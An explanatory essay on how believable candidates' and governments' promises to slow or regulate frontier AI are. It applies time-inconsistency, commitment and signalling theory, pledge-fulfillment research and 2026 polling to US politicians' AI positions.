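# Credibility of political commitments on AI policy and international coordination

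## What makes a political promise believable

Political commitments on artificial intelligence (AI) are promises by candidates and governments to slow the technology down, regulate it, or agree limits on it with other countries. Many of them concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building stronger ones. For example, a candidate for the American presidency might say, "I will slow AI and negotiate with China." Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator from Georgia and a possible presidential contender in 2028, came close to this when he told a rally in September 2026 that a capable president would "lead the world toward an AI treaty" (Colvin 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*).

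A candidate's promise to slow AI has two audiences. American voters must decide whether to support the candidate, and the Chinese government must decide whether to hold back its own AI work, which it would regret if the American slowdown never came. A voter who fears AI mostly wants to know whether the candidate will act at all, while officials in Beijing also want to know whom the slowdown would hurt. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a story in China's *Global Times*, reports one hostile interpretation. Chinese experts argued that American calls to slow down and calls not to stop share the aim of containing China and preserving US technological dominance. State media are weak evidence of what China's leaders privately think, but a campaign speech alone would do little to change that view.

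### Two reasons for doubt

A candidate may not mean a promise. This is an information problem, because candidates know their own intentions and listeners do not, and better evidence about the candidate would solve it.

Or the candidate may be sincere in November but have good reason to drop the promise by the following summer, when advisers report that a Chinese company has pulled ahead. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a deal that both sides want fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. A perfect lie detector would solve the information problem but not the commitment problem. A promise is credible to both audiences when they expect the promiser to keep it because doing so will still be in the promiser's interest when the time comes.

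Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gives the classic account of why honest governments break their word. The plan that is best when a government announces it may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out, a problem called time inconsistency. One of the paper's examples is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, and the government can announce that it will never pay for dams and levees. But people know that once enough houses stand there, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do. So they build, and the government pays for the dams and levees after all.

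The mathematics is short. Let welfare S depend on what people do in two periods, x₁ and x₂, and on government policy in each, π₁ and π₂. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ takes x₁ as fixed, and picks the policy at which

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government choosing the whole plan at the start would add another term to the left side:

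(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term is the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions, multiplied by the effect of those decisions on welfare. In the flood plain example, it represents the houses that nobody would have built if they had expected a different policy. By the second period the houses already exist, so the term drops out of the calculation and the government's best choice changes. The best choice is the same in both periods only if the term is zero.

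The problem can arise even when policymakers act in good faith. Kydland and Prescott argue that policymakers should not have discretion, but not because "they are stupid or evil". The problem doesn't depend on a divided society either. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even when all households are identical.

The same problem could arise with AI. Suppose a president announces that from 2030 the government will forbid the largest training runs. This would deter developers from building data centers for those runs only if they believed it. If they expected the government to relent once the data centers stood and towns depended on the jobs, they would build. The government would then have the same reason to relent as in the flood plain example, even if everyone in it had sincerely wanted the ban.

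Kydland and Prescott proposed replacing policymakers' discretion with rules that are slow to change and simple enough that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. They suggested that Congress might legislate economic policy rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. They would also have allowed faster changes in emergencies. For AI, that exception could make the delay ineffective, because a president would call a rival's breakthrough an emergency.

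### Binding oneself as a source of power

If a promise is weak because the promiser can change course, giving up some of that freedom can strengthen the promiser's position. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives the example of a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. Saying he won't pay more than $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows he would. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Even a price of $16,001 would then cost him $21,001 in total, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and nobody can cancel it, the buyer gets his price.

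A promise, like a threat, is more believable when its maker is bound to carry it out. Schelling's example is a corporation's legal right to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because the other party could not enforce the agreement. Similarly, a president who can reverse any policy at will has more freedom than one bound by law, but is less able to make Beijing a believable promise.

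Schelling also argues that enforceable promises matter most when two parties would both be better off cooperating, but each would gain by cheating if the other cooperated. If they must move at the same time, both need to be able to make such promises. But if one can bind itself not to cheat, the other can safely move first. So if the United States could visibly bind itself in this way, China could slow down before America did.

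Schelling remarks that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of committing themselves. In 1993, he recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that ancient enemies exchanged hostages and married their children to one another. Modern governments can use laws and treaties, though later governments may be able to undo them, and they can also stake their reputations. A leader who breaks a public promise may suffer politically at home, a penalty known as an audience cost. But staking a reputation works only if people learn both what the leader promised and what the leader then did. Schelling says it is not an option when either is secret or the outcome is impossible to observe.

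He does offer a way to start small. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does too, both may hesitate to pay first. If they split the sum into many small payments, neither risks more than one payment at a time.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make or abandon without penalty. It can still give listeners useful information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modeled a speaker who knows something the listener does not, and a listener whose response affects them both. The speaker can convey more when the two want similar outcomes.

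Suppose an official has seen secret test results and knows how dangerous a new AI system is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants a response that matches the danger, and the official wants one 10 points stronger. The public cannot trust an exact figure, because the official would have a reason to inflate it. But it can believe a rough report of "below 30" or "above 30". It answers the low report with a response of 15, the middle of that range, and the high report with 65. An official who knows that the danger is exactly 30 would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either answer, and so gains nothing by lying. Officials who see less danger prefer the low answer, and those who see more prefer the high one. If the official wanted a response 25 or more points stronger than the public did, even this rough report would not be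 believable.

Words alone can make a promise believable when the parties' interests align. Lecture slides from Columbia University describe a hunt that succeeds only if everybody joins, where each person privately knows how burdensome joining would be. Before the hunt, people who find it worthwhile say yes and the rest say no. Nobody gains by lying, because someone who does not want to hunt gets nothing from a false yes. Another outcome, called "babbling", is always possible, in which listeners ignore all statements and speakers have no reason to make informative ones. The example applies to governments discussing a slowdown only if each would rather slow down together than race ahead while the other holds back, because a government that most wants its rival to slow down alone will also say yes.

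So listeners look for a costly signal, an act whose cost would make someone who did not mean the promise less willing to take it. The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers could tell productive workers from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his example, productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and the others 1, and a given amount of schooling costs the productive ones half as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with y years of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The less productive would have to pay y to earn 1 more, so they don't get the schooling if y is above 1. The more productive pay only y/2, so they do get it if y is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 years therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even if the schooling teaches them nothing.

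A gesture distinguishes sincere candidates from insincere ones only if it is harder for the insincere to make. A large, donor-funded advertising campaign about AI safety costs both kinds of candidate the same, so it may show only that the candidate has donors.

Suppose that 30 of 100 candidates sincerely want to slow AI and 70 do not. A speech promising a slowdown is easy to give, so all 30 sincere candidates give it, and so do 63 of the others, or 90%. A voter who hears the speech should therefore put the chance of sincerity at 30 in 93, or 32%, barely up from 30%. Now suppose the voter instead sees a candidate do something that 80% of the sincere candidates would do but only 10% of the insincere ones would. That group includes 24 sincere candidates and 7 insincere ones, so the voter should put the chance of sincerity at 24 in 31, or 77%.

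The general rule is Bayes' theorem. The updated odds that a candidate is sincere equal the starting odds, 30 to 70, multiplied by how many times more likely a sincere candidate is than an insincere one to do what the candidate did. That multiplier is 1.1 for the speech and 8 for the act. An act that only 8% of sincere candidates and 1% of insincere ones would take would be just as persuasive, because its multiplier is also 8.

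But 77% is the chance that the candidate means it. The commitment problem remains, because even a sincere candidate may break the promise once in office. If sincere candidates kept the promise half the time and insincere ones never did, the costly act would raise the chance of a slowdown from 15% to 39%, while the speech would raise it to 16%.

Colvin reports that both nominees in Michigan's 2026 Senate race called for some kind of AI slowdown in September, the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed at a town hall and the Republican Mike Rogers in a post on X. El-Sayed's campaign objected in *AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026) that Rogers had dismissed concerns about AI as "fearmongering". Rogers may have sincerely changed his mind. His post followed a public warning from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and a series of hacks by AI agents had alarmed many people. But voters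 could not tell from Rogers's words whether his change of mind was sincere.

Alex Bores, a New York state lawmaker, gave a signal that was harder to fake when he championed an AI safety bill. AI companies spent millions of dollars against him, and he lost his congressional primary. The strength of the signal depends on what he expected when he took up the bill, because a risk that nobody foresees cannot deter insincere candidates. Other candidates can now see the risk, and Colvin notes that some in local races fear the same kind of spending. A candidate who takes up such a bill today therefore gives voters better evidence of sincerity than Bores could.

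### Why AI promises are harder to believe than most

AI is advancing quickly, and its politics are changing too. In August 2026, Otterbein and Thompson, in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI development*, asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential contenders about Senator Bernie Sanders's call to halt development. None embraced it, and about half did not reply. Less than four weeks later, Colvin found potential contenders rushing to show that they took the danger seriously, though they mostly talked about oversight. If positions can shift that much in a month, a promise made in 2028 about policy in 2030 should carry less weight. Rapid change also makes fixed rules a weaker remedy, because a rule precise enough to bind a government may soon describe obsolete systems, while a vaguer one leaves the government with the discretion the rule was supposed to remove.

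The gains from breaking an agreement may also be very large. President Trump, explaining in September 2026 why he was reluctant to slow down, said that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026), an Associated Press story. Vice President JD Vance believes that restricting American companies could give Beijing a strategic advantage, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Where the candidates stand on AI*. Schelling thought that many agreements hold only because each side values future dealings more than the gain from cheating once. If cheating once could decide the contest, there might be no future dealings worth protecting. It is uncertain whether a lead in AI would be that decisive, but a promise is already at risk if the leader who must keep it comes to believe that it would be.

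Finally, much of AI development happens out of sight. El-Sayed's platform would ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the research that produces stronger AI. It acknowledges the risk that such self-improvement "happens without our knowing it". Schelling gave the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". No one can measure whether the country has complied, and "I will slow AI" has the same problem. He advised writing the bargain in terms of something observable, even if that is not what the parties care about. For AI, that might mean counting chips or data centers, which are only a proxy for the progress that the candidate promised to slow.

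## How voters judge campaign promises

Courts will not enforce a president's campaign promise to slow AI. Whether presidents keep such a promise depends on what they want, how much they mind breaking a promise, and what voters can do if they break it. An American president can be elected only twice, so it also matters whether promises still influence a president who cannot run again.

### The threat of the next election

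The economist Alberto Alesina showed in 1988 how repeated elections can make promises credible. In an invented example, AI policy ranges from 0 (no limits) to 100 (a complete halt). One party wants 20, the other wants 80, and each has an even chance of winning any election. A party's dissatisfaction with a policy is the square of the policy's distance from what the party wants. If there were only one election, both parties might promise 50 to attract moderates, but voters would have no reason to believe them, because the winner would be free to set policy at the 20 or 80 it wanted.

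With many elections, a promise of 50 can be worth keeping. A policy of 50 costs each party 30², or 900, per term. If every winner does as it likes, a party pays nothing when it wins and 60², or 3,600, when it loses, which averages 1,800. Both parties therefore prefer the steady middle to the swings. A winner who breaks the promise saves 900 now. But if nobody trusts either party's promises again, it loses 900 on average in every later term. Let δ be the weight a party gives to each term compared with the one before. The party keeps its promise if

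900 ≤ 900 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 900 × δ/(1 − δ),

which is true when δ is at least ½. In other words, the party must care about the next term at least half as much as about this one.

A leader who cares only about the current term (δ = 0) breaks the promise. If everyone knew which election would be the last, promises would fail in earlier terms too. Nobody would keep a promise after the last election, so a leader in the term before it would have no future trust to protect, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier term. Parties avoid this problem because they have no known final election. A second-term president's party still wants to win the next election, so it has reason to press the president to keep the promise, but it has less leverage over someone who will never need its nomination again.

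Fearon's *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (1999) argues that voters use elections mainly to choose a good type of politician and only secondarily to enforce promises. Voters see too little of what politicians do to police them well. They also have trouble committing to punish a broken promise, because on election day a sensible voter considers what each candidate would do next. Suppose a president promised to limit AI and then let one dangerous project through, while the challenger would abolish every limit. Voters who fear AI will re-elect the president anyway, and the president, knowing this, has less reason to keep the promise.

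A president who keeps a promise to slow AI only to win re-election can be expected to drop it in the second term, while one who truly wants to slow AI can be expected to carry on. Term limits therefore make it possible to test how much re-election incentives matter compared with voters' choice of leader. *Elections and Deceptions* (Corazzini, Kube and colleagues, 2014) summarizes work by Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, who compared American governors under different term limits. They found that re-election incentives and the selection of better governors had effects of similar size on government performance. Performance covers more than promise-keeping, but the result suggests that voters have less hold over a leader in a final term, though their original choice still matters.

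### Keeping a promise when nobody can punish

Some politicians may keep promises simply because they dislike breaking them. This is hard to study in real politics, where almost everyone has a reputation to protect, so Corazzini and colleagues ran an experiment with 210 students at the University of Bonn. Each group had two candidates and five voters. Each candidate promised to share some part of a budget of 450 tokens, worth €18, and the winner could then share any amount, including nothing. The students played a single round anonymously, so breaking a promise could not hurt a winner's reputation or chances of re-election.

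In an experiment by Corazzini and colleagues, candidates who faced an election promised 325 tokens on average and gave 197. In groups where a die roll decided the result, candidates promised 165 and gave 76. A third set of groups held elections but allowed no promises, and candidates gave 41, so voting alone did not make winners generous. Competition led candidates to promise more, and having promised more, they gave more. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the promise, the gap in giving between the election groups and the die groups fell from 121 tokens to 57 and was no longer statistically significant.

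They explain this with a psychological cost of lying, which grows with the number of people the winner lets down. If a candidate promises P tokens, shares S of them and wins a fraction a of the vote, the cost is

θa(P − S)²/(2P),

where θ measures how much the candidate minds lying. Sharing one more token costs the winner one token and reduces the cost of lying by θa(P − S)/P. The winner does best where the two are equal, which means delivering a fraction 1 − 1/(θa) of the promise. With θ at 3, someone who won every vote would deliver 67% of the promise, and someone who won 60% of the vote would deliver 44%. The students' behavior followed this pattern. Before learning the result, candidates in the election groups decided how much they would give at each level of support, and they chose 247 tokens on average for a unanimous win and 151 for a win with 60%.

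The stakes were small, however. A student who kept the whole budget gained €18. A dislike of lying that deters a student from taking that money may not deter a president who believes that keeping a promise would give China a decisive lead.

Born, van Eck and Johannesson (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Election Promises*, ran a similar laboratory game in which politicians could sometimes stand again. Politicians kept their promises more often when re-election was possible, as Alesina's reasoning predicts. Voters punished politicians who broke promises, even when Born and colleagues adjusted for how much the politician had contributed or for what voters expected next time. Some voters therefore seem to punish the broken promise itself, which is hard to reconcile with the view that voters only look ahead and choose the better type of politician.

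### How often parties keep their promises

*The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries with what governments later did. Parties that went on to govern fulfilled a clear majority of their pledges at least in part, in some cases well above 80%. The average for American presidents' parties was over 60%.

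A 2016 draft of the study, which used slightly less data, describes the method in more detail. Thomson and colleagues counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later check whether what it promised had happened. "We support fair treatment for all" did not qualify. When nine researchers searched the same Canadian manifesto for pledges, any two of them agreed 74% of the time on average. Agreement was higher, at 93%, when seven researchers rated whether 40 pledges had been fulfilled.

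In the draft, governing parties at least partly fulfilled 59% of their 8,547 pledges. But 755 of these were promises to leave something as it was, and parties kept 89% of them. Without those, the figure drops to 56%. A candidate who promises to leave AI companies alone is therefore making a kind of promise that is easier to keep.

Parties that governed alone fulfilled the largest share of their pledges. British governing parties, all with parliamentary majorities, at least partly fulfilled 86% of theirs. Swedish single-party governments did so for 87% and a Swedish coalition for 68%. A party that shares power often has to give up some pledges to get into government. Britain's Liberal Democrats promised in 2010 to scrap university tuition fees, then formed a coalition with the Conservatives and agreed to triple them.

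Thomson and colleagues adjusted for economic growth, time in office and several other factors, and found that the odds of a party in a majority coalition fulfilling a pledge were 66% lower than those of a party governing alone with a majority. For example, if the single party had a 75% chance of fulfilling a pledge, the coalition party would have about a 50% chance. Within countries, the difference was no longer statistically significant once they added all their controls.

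Whether a party governed alone mattered more for keeping promises than whether it had a legislative majority. Single-party minority governments kept their promises about as well as single-party majority governments. In coalitions, a pledge had almost twice the odds of being fulfilled if another governing party had also made it. Controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference.

American presidents run the executive branch without a coalition partner, yet their parties fulfilled fewer pledges than single-party governments elsewhere. Having to bargain with Congress is a likely reason, but the United States was the only presidential system in the data, so other features of American politics could explain the gap. A promise to reach an AI agreement with China would be even harder to keep, since it also needs China's consent.

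The 60% average fulfillment rate gives minor and major pledges the same weight and includes pledges that governments fulfilled only in part, so it can't be read as the chance that a promise to slow AI will come true. Parties also make pledges that they have little chance of delivering but that show key supporters where they stand. For example, Republican platforms regularly pledged a constitutional amendment banning abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress.

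German governments at least partly fulfilled 45% of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition. Some of those parties had promised the same things as the winners, or things that any government would have done. So a high fulfillment rate doesn't prove that promises bind anyone, because parties often promise what they already intend to do. The rate helps voters predict what a party will do in ordinary circumstances. It is much less useful for predicting whether a president will keep a promise they have come to regret, which is the case that would worry a rival government.

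### What voters notice

Most people think worse of politicians than this record justifies. In an international survey, respondents in 31 of 33 countries were more likely to disagree than agree that members of parliament try to keep their promises. People judge more accurately when asked about a particular pledge. *Citizens' evaluations of the fulfillment of election pledges* (Thomson 2011) found that Irish voters' judgments depended most on what the government had actually done, though they were often more negative than the facts warranted. Pétry, Thomson and colleagues asked about 36 pledges in six countries and found that voters were right 62% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time if the only answers were kept or broken, so voters have some ability to judge pledges, but it is modest.

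*Trust and citizens evaluations of promise keeping* (Thomson and Brandenburg, 2018) reports a British survey experiment in which 4,825 people answered questions about six pledges from the 2010 election. The abandoned pledge on tuition fees had led to demonstrations and a public apology, and 80% knew that the government had broken it. Fewer people, 61%, knew that the government had missed its target for cutting immigration. It had kept its pledge to end compulsory retirement ages, with far less publicity, and only 54% said that it had kept this pledge even in part. Similarly, voters would probably notice if a president publicly abandoned an AI treaty, but they could easily miss it if an agency quietly stopped enforcing an AI licensing rule.

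Thomson and Brandenburg also randomly assigned half the respondents to read about "promises" by the governing parties and half to read about "proposals" with no party named. On a pledge to raise health spending every year, which the government had partly fulfilled, 48% of those who read "promise" said the government had not fulfilled it at all, against 38% of those who read "proposal". The effect was strongest among people with the least trust in the governing parties, for whom the "proposal" wording nearly doubled the odds of a favorable answer. Part of the public's cynicism seems to be a reaction to the idea of a politician's promise, regardless of what the politician did.

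Voters act on promises, at least when the benefit is easy to see. In *Promise voters to pad their wallets, and they will listen*, Jordahl (2015) reports that Swedish voters responded especially to pledges that would raise their own incomes. Germany's Christian Democrats promised in 2013 to give extra pension credits to mothers of children born before 1992. In *The Short Life of a Campaign Promise*, Ganslmeier found that the pledge won over many women who stood to gain, including former supporters of the Greens, but their support did not last. Slowing AI offers voters no such payment. Its main benefit, if it works, is preventing an accident, and voters may find it hard to credit anyone for something that didn't happen.

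*Making Policies Matter* provides the best evidence that keeping a promise wins votes. In this field experiment in the Philippines, researchers collected promises from candidates in consecutive mayoral elections and gave them to randomly chosen voters. Voters who learned only the current promises moved toward the candidates whose policies they preferred. Those who also learned the earlier promises rewarded mayors who had kept them, and thought those mayors more honest and competent. Honesty and competence are lasting traits, so these voters were partly choosing a type of person, as Fearon describes. A mayor who expected voters to have this information would also have a reason to keep the next promise.

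### Cues a voter can use

Specific promises are easier to check. A promise to send Congress a bill licensing the largest training runs within 100 days would have counted as a pledge under Thomson and colleagues' rules, while Ossoff's line about leading the world toward an AI treaty probably would not have. Naurin and Oscarsson (2017), in *When and Why Are Voters Correct in Their Evaluations of Specific Government Performance?*, found that political knowledge explained which Swedish voters judged pledges correctly better than attachment to the governing parties did. They argue that a specific question pushes people to use what they know. These findings do not show that politicians keep specific promises more often than vague ones. Thomson and colleagues could not compare the two because they excluded vague promises.

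Very large promises deserve extra doubt. In the Bonn experiment, voters expected more from candidates who promised more, up to about 375 of the 450 tokens, but bigger promises than that lowered their expectations. Born and colleagues found the same rise and fall in what voters believed, and a similar pattern in what politicians later contributed, so the voters' suspicion was reasonable. By analogy, a promise to halt AI worldwide should be less believable than a promise to license a few large projects. The analogy is loose because participants in the laboratory knew the size of the budget, whereas nobody knows how much a president could get from Beijing.

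A candidate's record of keeping promises is the cue with the most direct support, which comes from experiments in the Philippines and in Born and colleagues' laboratory. Past votes in a legislature are a slightly different kind of evidence. If the aim is to choose someone who wants to limit AI, as Fearon's account suggests, a vote for AI limits before the issue became popular should be informative. A vote for a bill that was certain to fail should count for less, because the legislator risked little and the vote changed nothing. These points about votes are theoretical, since the two experiments tested records of promise-keeping, not legislative votes.

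The case for considering what a candidate stands to lose by making a promise also comes from theory, specifically Spence's reasoning about signals. In the studies by Corazzini and colleagues and by Born and colleagues, promises were non-binding and candidates lost nothing by making them. The results therefore don't show how much more a voter should trust a candidate who gives up donors or takes on a powerful industry.

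An endorsement should be most informative when it comes from a group that shares the voter's aims, knows the subject and sometimes refuses to endorse. Voters learn little from the endorsement of a party ally who would back any nominee. Opposition can be informative too. AI companies know better than most voters what a bill would do to them, and the millions they spent against Bores suggest that they took him seriously. They may also have wanted to frighten other candidates, in which case the spending is weaker evidence about Bores himself.

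Voters can also consider who else has to agree to a promise. Thomson and colleagues found that pledges are more likely to be fulfilled when coalition partners share them, which suggests that an AI bill supported by both American parties is more likely to become law than one party's plan. This extrapolates from parliamentary coalitions, but the reasoning is similar because a partner who wants the same thing doesn't need persuading. A voter can also ask how much of the promise the president could deliver alone. Ordering an agency to test new AI systems requires fewer people's consent than signing and carrying out a treaty.

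These cues help only voters who have the information to use them. Duval and Pétry, in *Citizens' awareness of electoral campaign pledges*, point out that voters cannot choose a party for its pledges unless they know which party made which pledge. Independent trackers can help. Political scientists in Canada run one called the Polimeter and have followed election promises for more than ten years, according to Policy Options. But the people who look at trackers are likely to be those who already follow politics. In Britain, Thomson and Brandenburg estimated that the least knowledgeable voters had a 55% chance of recognizing that the government had at least partly kept a pledge, compared with 71% for the most knowledgeable. The chance of wrongly crediting the government with keeping a pledge it had broken was 16% for the least knowledgeable and 6% for the most knowledgeable.

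Loyalty interferes with how voters judge promises even when information is available. In the Philippine experiment, voters with clientelist ties, who depended on a candidate for favors, responded only weakly to promises. Attachment to a party can have a similar effect. Pétry and colleagues found that voters often rely on party loyalty and trust in politicians to decide whether a government has kept a pledge, and that these shortcuts sometimes help and sometimes mislead them.

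Thomson and Brandenburg found that people who trusted the governing party more were more likely to say it had at least partly fulfilled a pledge when it had. Among people asked about "promises", the chance was 54% for those who trusted the party least and 83% for those who trusted it most, a bigger gap than between the least and the most knowledgeable. They measured trust by how good a job people expected the party to do in government, which is close to liking the party. A president's supporters and opponents could disagree about whether the same half-enforced limit on AI fulfilled the president's promise.

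## What candidates have promised on AI and what it cost them

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and politicians in both parties were promising to do something about it. Such a popular promise is easy to make, but it is more credible if voters care enough to punish a politician who drops it. Voters may agree with a promise without caring that much.

### What voters want and how much they care

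In late September 2026 the polling center AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. According to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% thought it was too fast, roughly a quarter thought it was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, as did 54% of Republicans.

Someone can think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to slow it. Other polls measure views closer to policy. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the survey reported in *Trump and AI* (2026), 76% of 1,007 likely voters chose safety and 12% chose innovation when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Even among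 Republicans, 73% chose safety. But the question did not mention anything that voters might have to give up for safety.

The AP-NORC poll suggests what they might be reluctant to give up. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about competing with other countries. So if a Republican president abandoned a slowdown because China was catching up, many Republican voters would accept that excuse.

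Transformer, which published Stokel-Walker's guide to the candidates, headlined its own December 2026 poll "Voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown". A president could back a slowdown by giving a speech, signing a law or negotiating a treaty, which would be very different commitments.

Americans show little sign of preferring international rules to national ones. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, about 2,000 of them in the United States. They first asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" Agreement was strong in every country and among the highest in the United States. They then ran a conjoint experiment, which measures how much each feature of a proposal matters by varying several features at once. People chose between pairs of invented proposals,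 each of which put safety or innovation first, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation (roughly 56% to 44%). The preference for international rules was only about a quarter as large. Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. So a candidate can't expect promising a treaty to win more votes than promising domestic law. The experiment is only a rough guide to views on a slowdown, though, because the proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and Lundgren and Tallberg ran the survey in December 2025, nine months before the warnings and hacks that pushed American candidates to respond.

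Poll results differ on how much AI matters to voters, mainly because the questions are worded differently. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken just before the election, 42% of registered voters rated curbs on building AI data centers as very important or as their most important issue, as Stokel-Walker reports. In the same poll of 1,765 adults, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue, according to *Nine things on US voters’ minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026). The two figures aren't comparable, because a voter can call many issues very important but can name only one top issue.

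Voters rank AI low when they have to compare it with other issues. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues they cared about. A new organization founded by Alex Bores commissioned the poll and would presumably have preferred a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. Harbath's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters thought it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But that question combined AI rules with jobs, and voters could call a plan important without ranking it above other issues.

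Trust is lower still. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job. An April poll by Fox News (2026) had found 51% for the Democrats and 46% for the Republicans. That left only 3% for any other answer, so many people with little faith in either party probably chose the one they usually support. The Fox result alone would therefore not show a politician how many voters distrust both parties on AI.

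Suppose that 64 of every 100 voters think AI is developing too fast, and that a tenth of them, about six, would switch sides over a broken promise to slow it. Not all of them would notice the broken promise. Among Thomson and Brandenburg's British respondents, 61% knew that their government had missed its immigration target. If the same share noticed here, about four voters would remain. Some of them would trust the other party no more than their own and might stay home instead of switching. Losing four voters in a hundred could still decide a close election, but a president who believed that a slowdown was handing China a decisive lead might accept that loss.

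### What politicians have promised

Sanders's demands grew over the year. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on building data centers (Axios, *Democrats' divide over AI frames a debate for 2028*, 2025). By August 2026 he was telling the heads of AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". In September he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Krueger acknowledges in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers* (2026) that many people dismissed the bill as a messaging exercise. Republicans controlled Congress, so the bill's supporters were unlikely to have to live with its effects.

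When Otterbein and Thompson asked Democrats who might run for president in 2028 about halting AI, they mostly talked about data centers and energy instead. Senator Mark Kelly's spokesperson said there should be no data centers in communities that don't want them. The offices of Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker pointed to a bill that would make data centers pay their own energy costs. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticizing Sanders. "A pause is fine — but then what?" he asked, before turning to energy permits and power grid upgrades.

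Representatives Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were the only possible contenders who had expressed support for pausing data centers. In December 2025, Ocasio-Cortez's office declined to say whether she supported a moratorium. She has since co-sponsored the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which would pause large new AI data centers until federal AI rules exist, according to the *AI index* on electionodds.live, a site that follows prediction markets.

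Candidates for other offices moved faster. Rogers, the Republican Senate nominee in Michigan, backed a one-year moratorium on new data centers. Stacy Garrity, the Republican nominee for governor of Pennsylvania, supported a "pause", and Amy Acton, the Democratic nominee for governor of Ohio, supported a "conditional moratorium". Among sitting governors, JB Pritzker of Illinois revoked tax breaks for data centers, and Josh Shapiro's administration in Pennsylvania began to attack "irresponsible" data centers. Otterbein and Thompson call both moves stark reversals.

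Vance, by contrast, warned European leaders in Paris in February 2025 against burdensome AI rules. When AI executives asked for government oversight in September 2026, he said it felt like a "Trojan horse". Stokel-Walker explains that Vance worries about large companies using regulation to shut out smaller competitors. Vance has a point that listeners should discount advice from companies that stand to gain from it. But a rule can help a large company and still be necessary, so the companies' motives don't settle whether the danger is real.

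Vance's promise is probably easier to believe than those of his Democratic rivals. He has held the same position for at least 19 months in office, and he is mostly promising not to add rules. Promises to leave things as they are tend to be the easiest to keep. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, worries that Vance could surprise Democrats by endorsing a data-center moratorium, but Vance's record would give voters no reason to believe him if he did.

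A bill, an official act or a record in office makes it easier to tell what a politician is committed to. The table lists acts and records in office first, then bills, then statements alone.

| Politician | Commitment | Specific enough to check? | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pritzker | End tax breaks for data centers | Yes | He has done it |
| Vance | Resist heavy AI regulation | Partly | A consistent record in office |
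| Trahan and Obernolte | Safety and transparency rules for frontier AI | Yes | A bipartisan bill |
| Ocasio-Cortez | Pause large new AI data centers until federal rules exist | Yes | A bill |
| Van Hollen and Booker | Make data centers pay their own energy costs | Yes | A bill |
| Sanders and Casar | Ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI | Partly | A bill |
| Rogers | Pause new data centers for one year | Yes | A campaign position |
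| Ossoff | Lead the world toward an AI treaty | No | A speech |

Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced their FRONTIER Act in the House in the summer of 2026. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) says she is strengthening it. The new version would put independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a company's models if the company failed to deal with a catastrophic risk. This is much narrower than Sanders's pause, but more specific about who could order a pause and under what conditions.

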